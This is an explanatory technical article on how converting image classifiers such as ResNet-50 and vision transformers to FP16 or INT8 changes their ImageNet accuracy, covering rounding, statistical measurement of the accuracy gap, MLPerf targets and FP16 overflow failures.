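# How FP16 and INT8 quantisation change the accuracy of convolutional and transformer image classifiers

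## Number formats, image classifiers and the accuracy gap

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as golden retriever or suspension bridge. Engineers usually train classifiers in 32-bit floating point (FP32) and then run them in a format that uses fewer bits per number, either 16-bit floating point (FP16) or 8-bit integers (INT8). This conversion, called quantisation, rounds the numbers inside the network, which sometimes changes the predicted class. Depending on the network and the conversion software, the network can lose almost none of its accuracy or most of it.

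Those numbers include the weights, which stay fixed after training, and the activations, which are the values a layer outputs for a particular image. An INT8 classifier normally has both in 8 bits, a combination called W8A8, but the running sums inside a layer stay in 32-bit integers. Most conversions happen after training and involve no further learning, so they are called post-training quantisation (PTQ).

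### The formats and how they round

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base 2. Carson (2026), in *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations*, writes it as

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − offset) × 1.significand

The sign takes one bit. The exponent bits set the range of sizes that the format covers, and the significand bits, also called fraction bits, set how finely it distinguishes neighbouring values. Gao and Harms (2023), in *Half precision wave simulation*, tabulate the limits of FP32 and FP16, which appear here beside INT8:

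| | FP32 | FP16 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent bits / fraction bits | 8 / 23 | 5 / 10 | none |
| Largest value | 3.4 × 10^38 | 65,504 | depends on the step size |
| Smallest positive value at full precision | 1.2 × 10^−38 | 6.1 × 10^−5 | one step |
| Largest rounding error | 6.0 × 10^−8 of the value | 4.9 × 10^−4 of the value | half a step |

The rounding error in FP16 grows roughly in proportion to the value. The gap between neighbouring FP16 numbers is 1/1024 for values from 1 to 2 but 2 for values from 2,048 to 4,096, so FP16 cannot represent 2,049 exactly. In both ranges, the rounding error is less than 0.05% of the value. FP16's limited range is a bigger weakness than its rounding, because values too large for the format overflow to infinity.

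INT8 has only 256 values, the whole numbers from −128 to 127, and spaces them evenly. Google's *Post-training quantization* guide gives the mapping as real value = (integer − zero point) × scale, where the scale is the step size and the zero point is the integer that represents zero. The converter chooses both, and for activations it does so by running sample images through the network (calibration). If the step is 0.05 and the zero point is 0, the integers cover −6.4 to 6.35. A value of 5.03 becomes 5.05, an error of less than half a percent. A value of 0.03 becomes 0.05, which is also off by 0.02, but that is two thirds of the original value. Small values therefore have the largest relative errors. A single large outlier adds to the error, because the converter must either clip it or widen the step to reach it, which rounds the other values more coarsely.

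### What the smaller formats buy

The simplest benefit of quantisation is lower memory use. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network and the usual test case, has about 25.6 million weights, which take up about 102 megabytes in FP32, 51 in FP16 and 26 in INT8. Smaller formats also reduce traffic between memory and processor, which limits speed more than arithmetic does in many networks.

Speed gains are less dependable. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (Wu, Judd and colleagues, 2020) lists peak arithmetic rates for Nvidia's then-current Turing GPUs of 8 times the FP32 rate for FP16 and 16 times for INT8. It gives 4 times as the maximum INT8 speedup when memory bandwidth is the limit. On CPUs, INT8 can be slower than FP32. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran the same INT8 ResNet-50 file with the same software on four CPUs and compared each with FP32. INT8 was 1.83 and 2.11 times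 faster on two ARM processors with a dot-product instruction, which multiplies and adds several pairs of 8-bit numbers at once. It was 1.76 and 1.65 times slower on an Intel Core i9 and a small ARM core, which lack such an instruction. FP16 may not speed up CPU arithmetic either. Google's LiteRT, a runtime for phones and other small devices, by default converts FP16 weights back to FP32 on a CPU, so FP16 only saves storage there.

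Arm's Ethos-U processors, built for small connected devices, compute only in integers, so an engineer must quantise every operation that will run on one, as PyTorch's *Arm® Ethos™-U NPU Backend* page explains. On a graphics processor, an engineer can keep a few layers that quantise poorly in floating point. With an Ethos-U, those layers would have to run on some other part of the device.

### ImageNet, top-1 accuracy and the accuracy gap

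Most published accuracy figures for image classifiers are measured on ImageNet. The name usually refers to the subset used in an annual competition, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images (fifty per class) and 100,000 test images, with one label per image (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The organisers did not release the test labels, so researchers came to report results on the validation images. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) already did so for most of its experiments.

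Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images whose highest-scoring class matches the label. The accuracy gap is the FP32 top-1 accuracy minus the FP16 or INT8 top-1 accuracy, in percentage points, so a positive gap means a loss. A classifier that scores 76.0% in FP32 and 75.6% in INT8 has a gap of 0.4 points, or 200 fewer correct classifications on the 50,000-image validation set. Wu and colleagues instead divide the gap by the FP32 accuracy, so their "within 1%" allows this classifier to lose up to 0.76 points rather than a full point.

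Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect; a third of the images show objects from more than one class. Russakovsky and colleagues had earlier found only 5 errors in a check of 1,500 test images. Bad labels should distort the accuracy gap much less than accuracy itself, because both versions of the network are scored against the same labels. But a prediction marked wrong on a single image may only differ from a faulty label.

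### The parts of a classifier

A convolutional network gets its name from the convolution, which slides a small grid of weights (a filter, often 3 × 3) across the image or the previous layer's output. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. Each filter produces one output channel, and a layer may have hundreds. Each filter uses all the input channels in an ordinary convolution but only one in a depthwise convolution, so a 3 × 3 depthwise filter has nine weights. Depthwise convolutions need much less arithmetic, and networks designed for phones, such as MobileNet and EfficientNet, depend on them.

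Batch normalisation usually follows the convolution. It shifts and rescales each channel by amounts that are constant after training, so a converter can fold it into the convolution's weights and remove the separate step. An activation function then makes the otherwise linear computation nonlinear. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Some mobile networks use smoother functions that let small negative values through.

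A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. A 224 × 224 image gives 196 tokens if the patches are 16 pixels wide. The network's characteristic layer is attention, which recomputes each token as a weighted average of all the tokens. Softmax computes the weights by exponentiating a list of scores and dividing each result by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. With about 200 tokens, most weights are tiny and a few may be large, which makes them hard to represent accurately with evenly spaced integers.

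Transformers normalise with LayerNorm, which rescales each token using that token's own mean and standard deviation. LayerNorm computes these anew for each image, so a converter cannot merge it into the preceding layer's weights as it does with batch normalisation. The usual activation function is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps every negative input to a value between about −0.17 and 0.

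Convolutional and transformer classifiers both output one score per class, called a logit, and predict the class with the highest logit. Softmax can turn the logits into probabilities without changing their order. The logit margin is the highest logit minus the second highest.

### How rounding changes a prediction

Rounding in each layer disturbs the input of the next, and by the last layer every logit is slightly off its FP32 value. Usually the predicted class stays the same. If the FP32 logit for class a exceeds that for class b by a margin m, and the conversion adds errors e_a and e_b to the two logits, the new margin is m + e_a − e_b, so b overtakes a only if e_b − e_a is larger than m. If no logit moves by more than δ, the margin shrinks by at most 2δ, so every image whose top two FP32 logits differ by more than 2δ keeps its prediction.

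Yun, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Power of Pure 16-bit Floating-Point Neural Networks*, prove the same rule for probabilities. They consider 16-bit and 32-bit networks trained separately, but the proof uses only the two networks' outputs, so it also covers a converted network. The rule guarantees that images with wide enough margins keep their prediction, but many with thinner margins keep theirs too, for example when errors push both scores the same way and cancel.

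Whether rounding changes an image's predicted class depends partly on the logit margin, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the top two probabilities. Yun and colleagues use an invented four-class example with FP32 probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, which gives a margin of ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) describes a real photograph that ResNet-50 in FP32 labels golden retriever, with probability 0.14 against 0.12 for cocker spaniel, a margin of about 0.15. After INT8 conversion with LiteRT, the probabilities are 0.16 for cocker spaniel and 0.12 for golden retriever, a margin of about 0.29 the other way. Rounding therefore shifted the difference between the two logits by about 0.44. The same shift in the invented example would reduce the margin from 2.1 to about 1.6 and leave the predicted class unchanged.

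On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the gap between the top two probabilities is usually much larger than the error. Yun and colleagues found that the gap averaged 0.77 after ten passes through the training data, while the largest error on each image averaged 0.003. Those errors include differences between two separate training runs, so rounding causes only part of them. But the smallest gap in the set was below 0.0001, and the largest error was 0.17.

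Rane tested the idea on larger networks, measuring margins between probabilities rather than logits. On DeiT tiny, a small vision transformer, 84% of the predictions that changed under LiteRT's INT8 conversion were for the tenth of images with the smallest margins. On ResNet-50, with each of the four converters Rane used, the changed image had the smaller margin in at least 90% of pairs made up of one changed and one unchanged image. The pattern was weaker on MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, where INT8 conversion did serious damage and changed confident predictions as well as doubtful ones. The rule still holds there, because the errors were large enough to exceed wide margins.

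### The gap is a net figure

A changed prediction is an image to which two versions of a network assign different top classes. Some changes turn a right answer wrong, some turn a wrong answer right, and some swap one wrong answer for another. Images that both versions get right add equally to both accuracies and drop out of the subtraction, which leaves

accuracy gap = 100 × (right-to-wrong changes − wrong-to-right changes) / number of images

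*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on replacing one model with another, calls cases that change from right to wrong negative flips and cases that change from wrong to right positive flips. The accuracy gap reflects only the difference between the two counts.

Quantisation can change many predictions while barely changing accuracy. Rane converted ResNet-50 to INT8 with ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running converted networks, and tested it on 7,854 images from 20 ImageNet classes. The INT8 version corrected 102 of the FP32 version's errors and made 114 new ones. This net loss of 12 images lowered accuracy by 0.15 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. Yet 320 predictions (4.07%) changed, so about 104 must have moved from one wrong class to another. Rane expects higher rates of change on the full 1,000 classes.

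Right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips probably come close to cancelling because small quantisation errors mainly change predictions where the top two scores nearly tie. In those cases the right class is second almost as often as first, so the errors correct about as many predictions as they break. Larger errors also change predictions with wide margins, where the FP32 network is mostly right, so nearly all of those changes reduce accuracy. Rane's figures fit this account. With the same converter, 26.48% of MobileNetV3 Large's predictions changed and its accuracy fell by 13.81 points, so the net loss was about half the number of changed predictions. For ResNet-50, it was 12 out of 320.

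The accuracy gap cannot exceed the share of predictions that quantisation changes, because each changed prediction alters the number of correct answers by at most one. But the gap can be zero even when many predictions change, if as many become correct as become wrong. This matters when software acts on individual predictions. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), new errors can disrupt the steps after the classifier even when average accuracy has improved.

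## Measuring the gap reliably

INT8 quantisation often lowers the accuracy of a network such as ResNet-50 by a few tenths of a percentage point, and an ordinary measurement mistake can cause a larger error than that. The safest procedure is to reproduce the published FP32 accuracy, run the FP32 and INT8 versions on the same full validation set with the same preprocessing, record every prediction, and then report the gap with its uncertainty.

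### Reproducing the published FP32 accuracy

The FP32 run comes first because it tests image loading, labels, class order and scoring without the conversion. If the FP32 network scores two percentage points below its published accuracy, the cause will probably affect the INT8 run too.

A published accuracy applies to one particular set of weights, and PyTorch distributes two sets for ResNet-50. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* lists FP32 top-1 accuracies of 76.130% for the older set and 80.858% for the newer one, and INT8 accuracies of 75.920% and 80.282%, so the gaps are 0.21 and 0.58 points. Pairing the newer FP32 figure with the older INT8 figure gives a gap of 4.9 points, and the opposite mix-up makes INT8 look 4.2 points better than FP32. This mistake is easy to make because the library's default option loads whichever weights its maintainers currently consider best, and that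 choice can change between versions. Naming the weights explicitly is safer.

Each of the 50,000 images is worth 0.002 percentage points, so 76.130% means exactly 38,065 correct answers. An engineer may get a different number because JPEG decoders and resizing routines produce slightly different pixels, but a shortfall of half a point needs an explanation before any conversion starts. One possible cause is that the network is in training mode, where batch normalisation uses the mean and spread of the current batch instead of its stored constants.

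### Fixing the preprocessing

Preprocessing turns a photograph of any size into the array of numbers that the network takes as input. For many ImageNet classifiers, this means resizing the shorter side to 256 pixels, cutting a 224 × 224 square from the centre, and shifting and scaling the three colour channels by fixed amounts. According to PyTorch, the right preprocessing depends on how the network was trained and can differ even between two sets of weights for the same architecture. Its library therefore bundles the matching steps with each set of weights.

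Shin found that switching between the usual resize and crop and a "squash", which distorts the whole picture to fit the input square, changed top-1 accuracy by 1.07 points, while quantisation lowered it by 0.12 points. If the FP32 and INT8 versions use the same preprocessing, most of the 1.07 points cancels in the subtraction. But if an engineer takes the FP32 figure from a published table and runs only the INT8 version, with the squash, the gap could look like 1.2 points, ten times its real size.

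The simplest safeguard is to preprocess the images once, save the result and feed the same files to both versions. A 224 × 224 colour image takes about 150 kilobytes as 8-bit pixels, so the validation set needs about 7.5 gigabytes.

### Running the full validation set

Running 50,000 images on a small device can take hours, but a smaller sample can give misleading accuracy. Shin compared a 1,000-image subset of ImageNet with the full validation set for eight model configurations. The subset overstated top-1 accuracy by 8.41 to 10.39 points, with an average of 9.77.

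Chance can't explain an error of 9.77 points. For a network that scores 76%, the standard error of the accuracy on 1,000 random images is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 1,000), or 1.35 points, so the error is about seven times that. The images in the subset must have been easier than average. Subtracting a constant wouldn't correct the figures, because the overstatement varied by almost 2 points between configurations, several times the gap an engineer usually wants to measure.

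The subset also reversed the sign of three quantisation deltas (changes in accuracy after conversion) and changed whether the difference was statistically significant in 5 of 13 comparisons. The paired calculation below shows why even a random subset of this size would often get the sign wrong.

### Recording each prediction

For every image, the engineer should save the file name, the correct label, the class that each version predicts and each version's top two logits. Two accuracy totals are not enough, because they don't show how many images changed in each direction. Take an invented example in which FP32 scores 76.0% on the full validation set and INT8 scores 75.8%:

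| | INT8 right | INT8 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 right | 37,000 | 1,000 | 38,000 |
| FP32 wrong | 900 | 11,100 | 12,000 |
| Total | 37,900 | 12,100 | 50,000 |

The conversion turned 1,000 right answers wrong and 900 wrong answers right, a net loss of 100 images or 0.2 points.

The record also helps to catch software that fails without an error message. Shin found several such cases. One program listed its Nvidia GPU back end as available but ran the network on the CPU, because a library file was missing from the search path. The only clue was the speed, which was 11.83 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.41 after the repair. A bug in an output buffer cut top-1 accuracy to 0.14%, about what random guessing would achieve on 1,000 classes. Some INT8 models fell back to FP32 on the CPU.

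That last failure is the most misleading, because comparing FP32 with itself gives a gap of zero, which looks like a perfect conversion. Checking the saved predictions would expose it, because they would all be identical. A real INT8 conversion nearly always changes some predictions, even when accuracy barely moves.

### The paired standard error

Running the same files again on the same device should give the same gap, because the validation images never change. The standard error estimates how much the gap would vary across different samples of 50,000 photographs of the same kind.

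To calculate it, give each image a score of +1 if the conversion turned a right answer wrong, −1 if it turned a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise. The gap is the average score, (b − c) / n, for b right-to-wrong changes, c wrong-to-right changes and n images. The usual formula for the standard error of an average then gives

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

In the example, b + c is 1,900 and the subtracted term is 0.2, so the standard error is √1,899.8 / 50,000, or 0.087 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 0.03 to 0.37 points.

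McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, uses the same counts to ask whether there is a loss at all. If the conversion were neutral, each of the 1,900 images would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like 1,900 tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 100 / 43.6 ≈ 2.3

If the two versions were equally accurate, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 2% of the time, so the loss is probably real. The 48,100 images that both versions get right or both get wrong do not affect z.

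The two versions are tested on the same images, so their accuracies are not independent. If a sample happens to contain many hard photographs, both accuracies fall together and the difference between them barely changes. A common mistake is to combine the two standard errors, each about 0.19 points, as if the accuracies came from separate sets of images. This gives the difference a standard error of √(0.19² + 0.19²), or about 0.27 points, which is three times the correct figure. It also lowers z to 0.7, so a real loss looks like noise.

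At the same rates of change, a random sample of 1,000 images would contain about 20 right-to-wrong and 18 wrong-to-right changes. The expected gap would still be 0.2 points, but with a standard error of 0.6 points, so INT8 would score higher than FP32 in roughly one sample in three. The three reversed signs in Shin's subset are therefore unsurprising, even ignoring that its images were unusually easy.

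Rane's test of ResNet-50 with ONNX Runtime was larger, with 7,854 images. There were 114 new errors and 102 corrections, so the gap was 0.15 points, with a standard error of 0.19 points and a z of 0.8. If the rates stayed the same, distinguishing this gap from zero would take about 45,000 images, nearly the whole validation set.

When very few classifications change between right and wrong, as can happen with FP16, the z approximation is unreliable and an exact calculation is better. Suppose 6 images change from right to wrong and 1 from wrong to right. The formula gives z = 1.9, which corresponds to a probability of about 6%. The exact calculation, which treats the seven changes as fair coin tosses, gives 12.5%.

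The interval is usually more useful than the result of a significance test. An engineer who can accept a loss of 0.5 points can approve the conversion in the worked example, because the whole interval lies below that limit. With 1,000 images, the interval would run from about −1.0 to 1.4 points, which is too wide to justify either approving or rejecting the conversion.

This interval does not cover every source of variation. A different set of calibration images would produce a slightly different INT8 network, so it is worth repeating the conversion with several sets and reporting the spread. Results also vary with the chip. Shin found that the same INT8 file gave different top classes for about 4% of images on processors with different integer kernels (the low-level routines that carry out the arithmetic).

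Trying ten conversion settings on the validation set and reporting the best one biases the measured gap, because the best result is partly due to luck. It is better to choose the settings on, say, 10,000 of the images and measure the gap on the other 40,000. In the worked example, this would raise the standard error only from 0.087 to 0.097 points. The calibration images should come from the training set, so that none of them are also used to measure accuracy.

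### Why small published gaps cannot be ranked

The INT8 accuracy gaps given in different frameworks' documentation rarely measure the same thing. If one framework's documentation gives ResNet-50 a gap of 0.2 points and another's gives 0.3, the first converter is not necessarily better.

The networks may differ. PyTorch's older ResNet-50 scores 76.13% in FP32, while the one in the industry benchmark MLPerf scores 76.46%. That 0.33-point difference is larger than PyTorch's 0.21-point gap for the older weights. Preprocessing, calibration images, the test set and the definition of the gap may also differ. Wu and colleagues, for example, divide the accuracy loss by the FP32 accuracy.

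Even within one framework, the measured gap can vary with the hardware. The 2022.3 edition of *Model Accuracy* for OpenVINO, Intel's software for running trained networks, gives DenseNet-121, a convolutional classifier, an INT8 loss of 0.31 points on a desktop CPU, 0.32 on a server CPU and 0.30 on a GPU. These losses differ by at most 0.02 points, or about ten images. The reported sign can also change between editions. For EfficientDet-D0, a network that locates objects, the 2022.3 edition lists 0.88 on the desktop CPU, while the 2023.3 edition lists −0.84 on the same CPU. The most likely explanation is that Intel switched from reporting the loss to reporting INT8 minus FP32, so copying both numbers into one table unchanged would make one of the losses look like a gain.

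Chance also affects comparisons between gaps. If two gaps each have a standard error of 0.09 points and the errors are independent, the difference between the gaps has a standard error of about 0.12 points. The gaps would need to differ by about a quarter of a point to be distinguishable from chance. Published tables seldom give the number of predictions that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so a reader usually can't calculate the standard error for a particular pair.

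In a fair comparison, both frameworks convert the same FP32 file, and the resulting INT8 versions are tested on the same images. The paired test then applies to these two versions, where b is the number of images that only the first classifies correctly and c is the number that only the second does. Rane's study of four converters started from shared weights for this reason.

### MLPerf's accuracy targets

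MLPerf Inference is a benchmark in which companies compete on how fast their systems run trained networks. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind it, sets a minimum accuracy for each test because companies could otherwise gain speed by rounding more coarsely. For the v5.1 round in 2025, MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* lists an image classification test for edge devices (machines outside data centres) that runs ResNet-50 v1.5, a common variant of ResNet-50, on 224 × 224 ImageNet images. The target is 99% of the FP32 accuracy, which is 76.46%.

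The lowest passing accuracy is therefore about 75.70%, which allows a loss of 0.76 points, or 382 images. PyTorch's two INT8 versions of ResNet-50 keep 99.7% and 99.3% of their own FP32 accuracies, so both would meet a 99% target measured that way. To compare hardware and software on equal terms, MLPerf's closed division requires every company to use the reference model, and only the open division allows retraining.

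ResNet-50 matters less to the MLPerf Inference benchmark than it used to. In the v5.0 round, Meta's language model Llama 2 70B overtook it as the most frequently submitted test, according to AIwire's *MLPerf v5.0 Reflects the Shift Toward Reasoning in AI Inference* (2025). In *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, which announced the April 2026 round, MLPerf head Kanter listed no new image classifier and did not mention ResNet-50. The only new edge test was YOLOv11, which detects objects. A company preparing a submission should therefore take the model and the target from the current rules, which MLCommons treats as the official source.

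The mobile edition of MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* has a looser accuracy target. Its v4.1 table sets a minimum of 81% for the large convolutional version of MobileNetV4, which Google designed to run well on phone CPUs, GPUs and neural accelerators. The model scores 82.68% in FP32, so the target is about 98% of FP32 accuracy and allows a loss of 1.68 points, or 840 images on the full validation set. The target for the previous phone classifier, MobileNetEdgeTPU, was also about 98% of its FP32 accuracy (74.66% against 76.19%).

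## Converting a classifier to FP16 and checking the result

Converting to FP16 is simpler than converting to INT8 because it needs no calibration images and no choice of scale. The converter rounds every weight to the nearest FP16 number, and the processor then does most of its arithmetic in FP16. The accuracy of convolutional classifiers typically changes by a few hundredths of a percentage point. Some vision transformers lose several percentage points, and a few predict the same class for every image, usually because a number inside the network has exceeded 65,504, the largest value FP16 can hold.

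### What the conversion does to the numbers

FP16 stores 10 fraction bits and has an implicit leading 1, giving it 11 significant bits and a rounding error below about 0.05%. The weight 0.1, for example, becomes 0.09998. Below about 0.00006, FP16 represents smaller numbers with fewer and fewer significant bits, down to its smallest positive value, about 6 × 10^−8. A weight near 0.000001 can be off by 3%, and one below 3 × 10^−8 becomes zero. These errors rarely matter, because a tiny weight adds little to a sum that also includes weights of ordinary size.

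Converting to FP16 rounds the weights once, but the activations pick up new rounding errors in every layer. A convolution multiplies weights by activations and adds up the products. If both factors are off by at most 0.05%, each product is off by at most about 0.1%, and the errors partly cancel in the sum. The relative error is larger when positive and negative products nearly cancel. If the positive products add up to 10 and the negative ones to −9, the total is 1, but the error can reach 0.1% of 19, which is nearly 2% of the total.

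Long sums can also lose accuracy in FP16. If you add 1 repeatedly, the total stops at 2,048, because FP16 cannot represent 2,049 and rounds it back down. Each logit in ResNet-50 is a sum of 2,048 products, so sums of this length occur in practice. Many GPU routines therefore multiply in FP16, add in FP32 and round only the total to FP16.

An engineer should find out which of these steps the software performs in FP16. If the runtime stores weights in FP16 but computes in FP32, as LiteRT does by default on a CPU, the evaluation tests only the effect of rounding the weights. *Quantized Edge Inference of a Self-Supervised SAR-Optical Encoder on Commodity x86 Hardware* (2026) reports FP16 and FP32 scores that match to four decimal places for a satellite-image network, but FP16 was no faster on the CPU. This would be expected if the CPU computed in FP32, in which case the matching scores don't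 show whether activations would overflow in FP16.

The FP32 baseline may also include some of FP16's rounding. According to NVIDIA's *Accuracy Considerations*, TensorRT, the company's software for running trained networks on its GPUs, enables a format called TF32 by default. TF32 has the range of FP32 but only 10 fraction bits, like FP16. An engineer who wants to measure the full effect of converting to FP16 should turn TF32 off in the FP32 build.

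### Why the predicted class usually stays the same

An image keeps its predicted class if every class score changes by less than half the gap between the top two scores. Yun and colleagues prove a lemma for probabilities with the condition Γ ≥ 2δ, where Γ is the difference between the two highest FP32 probabilities and δ is the largest change in any class's probability.

The lemma holds for any architecture, provided the outputs are finite. When Γ is exactly 2δ, the two classes can tie, and the software's tie-breaking rule then decides the label, so the lemma should require Γ to be strictly greater than 2δ. Ties are more common in FP16 than in FP32 because FP16 values between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart, so two nearby logits can round to the same number.

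A more serious limitation is that δ has to be measured by running both versions on the image, and anyone who has done that can compare the labels directly. The lemma explains why small errors are harmless, but it can't be used to predict how many labels a conversion will change.

Yun and colleagues expect most images to satisfy the condition because training pushes the probability of the right class towards 1. On the MNIST digits, the average margin reached 0.99 after a thousand passes through the training data, while the average error was only 0.003. ImageNet margins are often much smaller, but FP16 errors can be small there too. Rivas-Gomez, Peña and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Vision Processing Unit as Co-processor for Inference*, found that the probability GoogLeNet gave to its predicted class differed by an average of 0.0044 between FP32 and FP16 on correctly classified images.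 If no class's probability changed by more than that, an image with top two probabilities of 0.14 and 0.12 would keep its label, because the 0.02 gap is more than twice the error.

A few errors are far larger than the average. After a thousand passes, the largest error on any MNIST image was 0.995, almost the whole range of a probability. *Revisiting 16-bit Neural Network Training* (Yun, Choi et al., 2023) attributes such cases to probable overflow or underflow. But it compared two separately trained networks, which may instead have learned different answers for an ambiguous digit. Either way, the lemma gives no guarantee when δ is that large.

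### Measured gaps in convolutional networks and transformers

Rivas-Gomez and colleagues ran GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The top-1 error was 31.92% in FP16 on the Myriad 2, a low-power vision chip, and 32.01% in FP32 on a CPU. The FP16 error was 0.09 percentage points lower, a difference of 45 images. The two chips ran different software, so rounding to FP16 may not be the only cause.

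Later figures show the same pattern across several architectures. MMDeploy's *Benchmark*, from a toolkit that converts vision networks for different runtimes, gives these top-1 accuracies for TensorRT:

| Network | FP32 (%) | FP16 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.88 | 69.86 | 0.02 |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 77.74 | 77.75 | −0.01 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 69.55 | 69.54 | 0.01 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.86 | 71.87 | −0.01 |
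| Vision Transformer | 85.43 | 85.42 | 0.01 |
| Swin Transformer | 81.18 | 81.18 | 0.00 |

The largest gap is ten images out of 50,000. Two of the networks, ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV2, use depthwise convolutions, which often reduce accuracy in INT8. FP16 handles them well because its rounding error scales with each value, so a channel with small weights keeps nearly the same relative precision as a channel with large ones.

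The benchmark's software is several years old, but a 2026 experiment gives a similar result for convolutional networks. In *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification*, Nishikawa (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish six species of raptor, using 14 image sizes and 30 random seeds for each size. The classifiers ran with TensorRT on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer. At every size, ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV4 stayed within 0.1 percentage points of their FP32 accuracy, or about two of the 1,882 test images. *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026) describes a related classifier, an EfficientNet-B0 that its developers kept in FP16 after their attempts at INT8 failed. They saw no substantial loss from FP16.

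ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, did much worse in Nishikawa's test. Its FP16 accuracy was within 0.1 points of FP32 for images up to 64 pixels wide, but was 1.07 points lower at 80 pixels, 4.42 lower at 112 and 5.56 lower at 224, where it fell from 93.57% to 88.01%. For one seed, the FP16 and FP32 versions disagreed on 14% of the images.

Rebuilding the network entirely in FP32 on the same device brought the test accuracy back to within 0.03 points of the server's, but took 2.5 times as much GPU time. The FP16 build's low precision therefore caused the loss, although Nishikawa did not trace it to a particular operation. Attention is a plausible source because it combines values from all the patches, and a 224-pixel image has 196 patches while a 64-pixel image has 16. But each image size also had its own retrained weights, which might explain the pattern instead.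 If the FP32 build used TensorRT's default TF32 arithmetic, its multiplications were about as coarse as FP16's, and FP16's narrower range would be the likelier cause.

An architecture's name is a poor guide to its FP16 accuracy. The two vision transformers had gaps of 0.01 and 5.56 points, in tests that used different weights, input sizes and builds. A developer who combined Nishikawa's server accuracy with the Jetson's FP16 speed would have chosen ViT-S/16 for some accuracy targets that it misses by several points on the device.

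Yun, Choi and colleagues trained 12 architectures from scratch in FP16 and FP32 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50 runs per architecture. The FP16-trained networks averaged 0.2 points below the FP32-trained ones, and the differences ranged from 0.4 points better to 0.6 worse. These figures do not estimate the loss from converting a finished network, because they include the effect of rounding on every weight update and compare networks that end up with different weights.

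### Operations that overflow or underflow

**Normalisation** is a common source of overflow because it squares numbers and adds up the squares. In FP16, squaring any value of 256 or more overflows, and the sum of many smaller squares can overflow too. LayerNorm computes a variance over all the numbers in a token. If it adds the squares before dividing by their count, the sum overflows once the typical distance from the mean exceeds √(65,504 / width), which is about 13 for a token of 384 numbers and about 7 for a token of 1,280.

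Hu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP-NBV*, observed a failure of this kind in vision transformers that estimate human body shape. They cast each network entirely to FP16. The networks with token widths of 384, 768 and 1,024 kept their FP32 accuracy, but the errors of the two with a width of 1,280 rose from 47.6 to 52.4 millimetres and from 47.3 to 128.8 millimetres. Hu and colleagues attribute the overflow to activations of about ±14, whose squares would sum to roughly 1,280 × 14², or 250,000. But the same calculation gives 75,000 for the network with a width of 384, which also exceeds the FP16 limit, yet that network worked. Presumably only the largest activations reach ±14. The measurements support a link between width and overflow, but they don't establish a safe width for other networks.

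Batch normalisation is less of a risk in a converted classifier, because its constants are fixed and the converter usually folds them into the convolution. It can overflow if the software computes the statistics afresh. Ji (2019) ran into this problem in *HG-Caffe*, a phone GPU runtime, with image values from 0 to 255. The square of 255 is 65,025, which fits in FP16, but the sum of two such squares does not. Ji also warns of underflow when the software computes a mean by multiplying a sum by 1/length. The reciprocal starts to lose precision for lengths above about 16,000 and becomes zero above about 33 million. To avoid these problems, Ji averaged the data in groups and scaled large values by 1/32 before squaring them, then undid the scaling later.

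An attention score is the sum of the products of matching entries in two lists of numbers, a query and a key. If each list has 64 entries and every entry is 32, the score is 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536, which overflows in FP16. Transformers divide the score by the square root of the list's length, here 8, but this helps only if the software divides before adding up the products.

Softmax exponentiates the scores, and e^x exceeds FP16's maximum of 65,504 when x is above about 11.1. Implementations normally avoid this by first subtracting the highest score from every score, so the largest exponential is 1. The exponentials of scores more than about 17 below the highest then become zero, which usually does little harm because they would have been tiny anyway. The sigmoid function, which some convolutional networks use to rescale channels, also contains an exponential. Yun and colleagues calculated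 the sigmoid in FP16 for every finite input and found an average relative error of 4.85%, but an average absolute error of only 0.00007, because the large relative errors occur where the output is close to zero.

Some transformers also have a few activations far larger than the rest. In Nishikawa's test of DINOv2-L, a large vision transformer pretrained without labels, the biggest activation inside blocks 18 to 20 was 87. In the last three blocks and the classification layer, the biggest was 356,409, more than five times the FP16 limit. DINOv3-L, a related network, reached 155,118, also above the limit.

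### How an overflow shows up in the predictions

The effect depends on how the network uses the infinity. If only the variance in LayerNorm overflows, the division turns every finite value into zero. The token then loses all information about the image, and later layers do the same calculation for every photograph. If the network subtracts one infinity from another or divides one by another, the result is NaN ("not a number"), which spreads through later sums and can reach every logit. An overflow that affects only some images or tokens may look like an ordinary accuracy loss of a few points.

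DINOv2-L failed completely when Nishikawa built it entirely in FP16. Of the 1,882 test images, 1,881 produced identical logits, and accuracy fell to 12%, below the 17% expected from random guessing among six classes. The FP16 build took 8.0 milliseconds per image, compared with 16.0 for the correct FP32 build, so it would have looked successful in a test that measured only speed.

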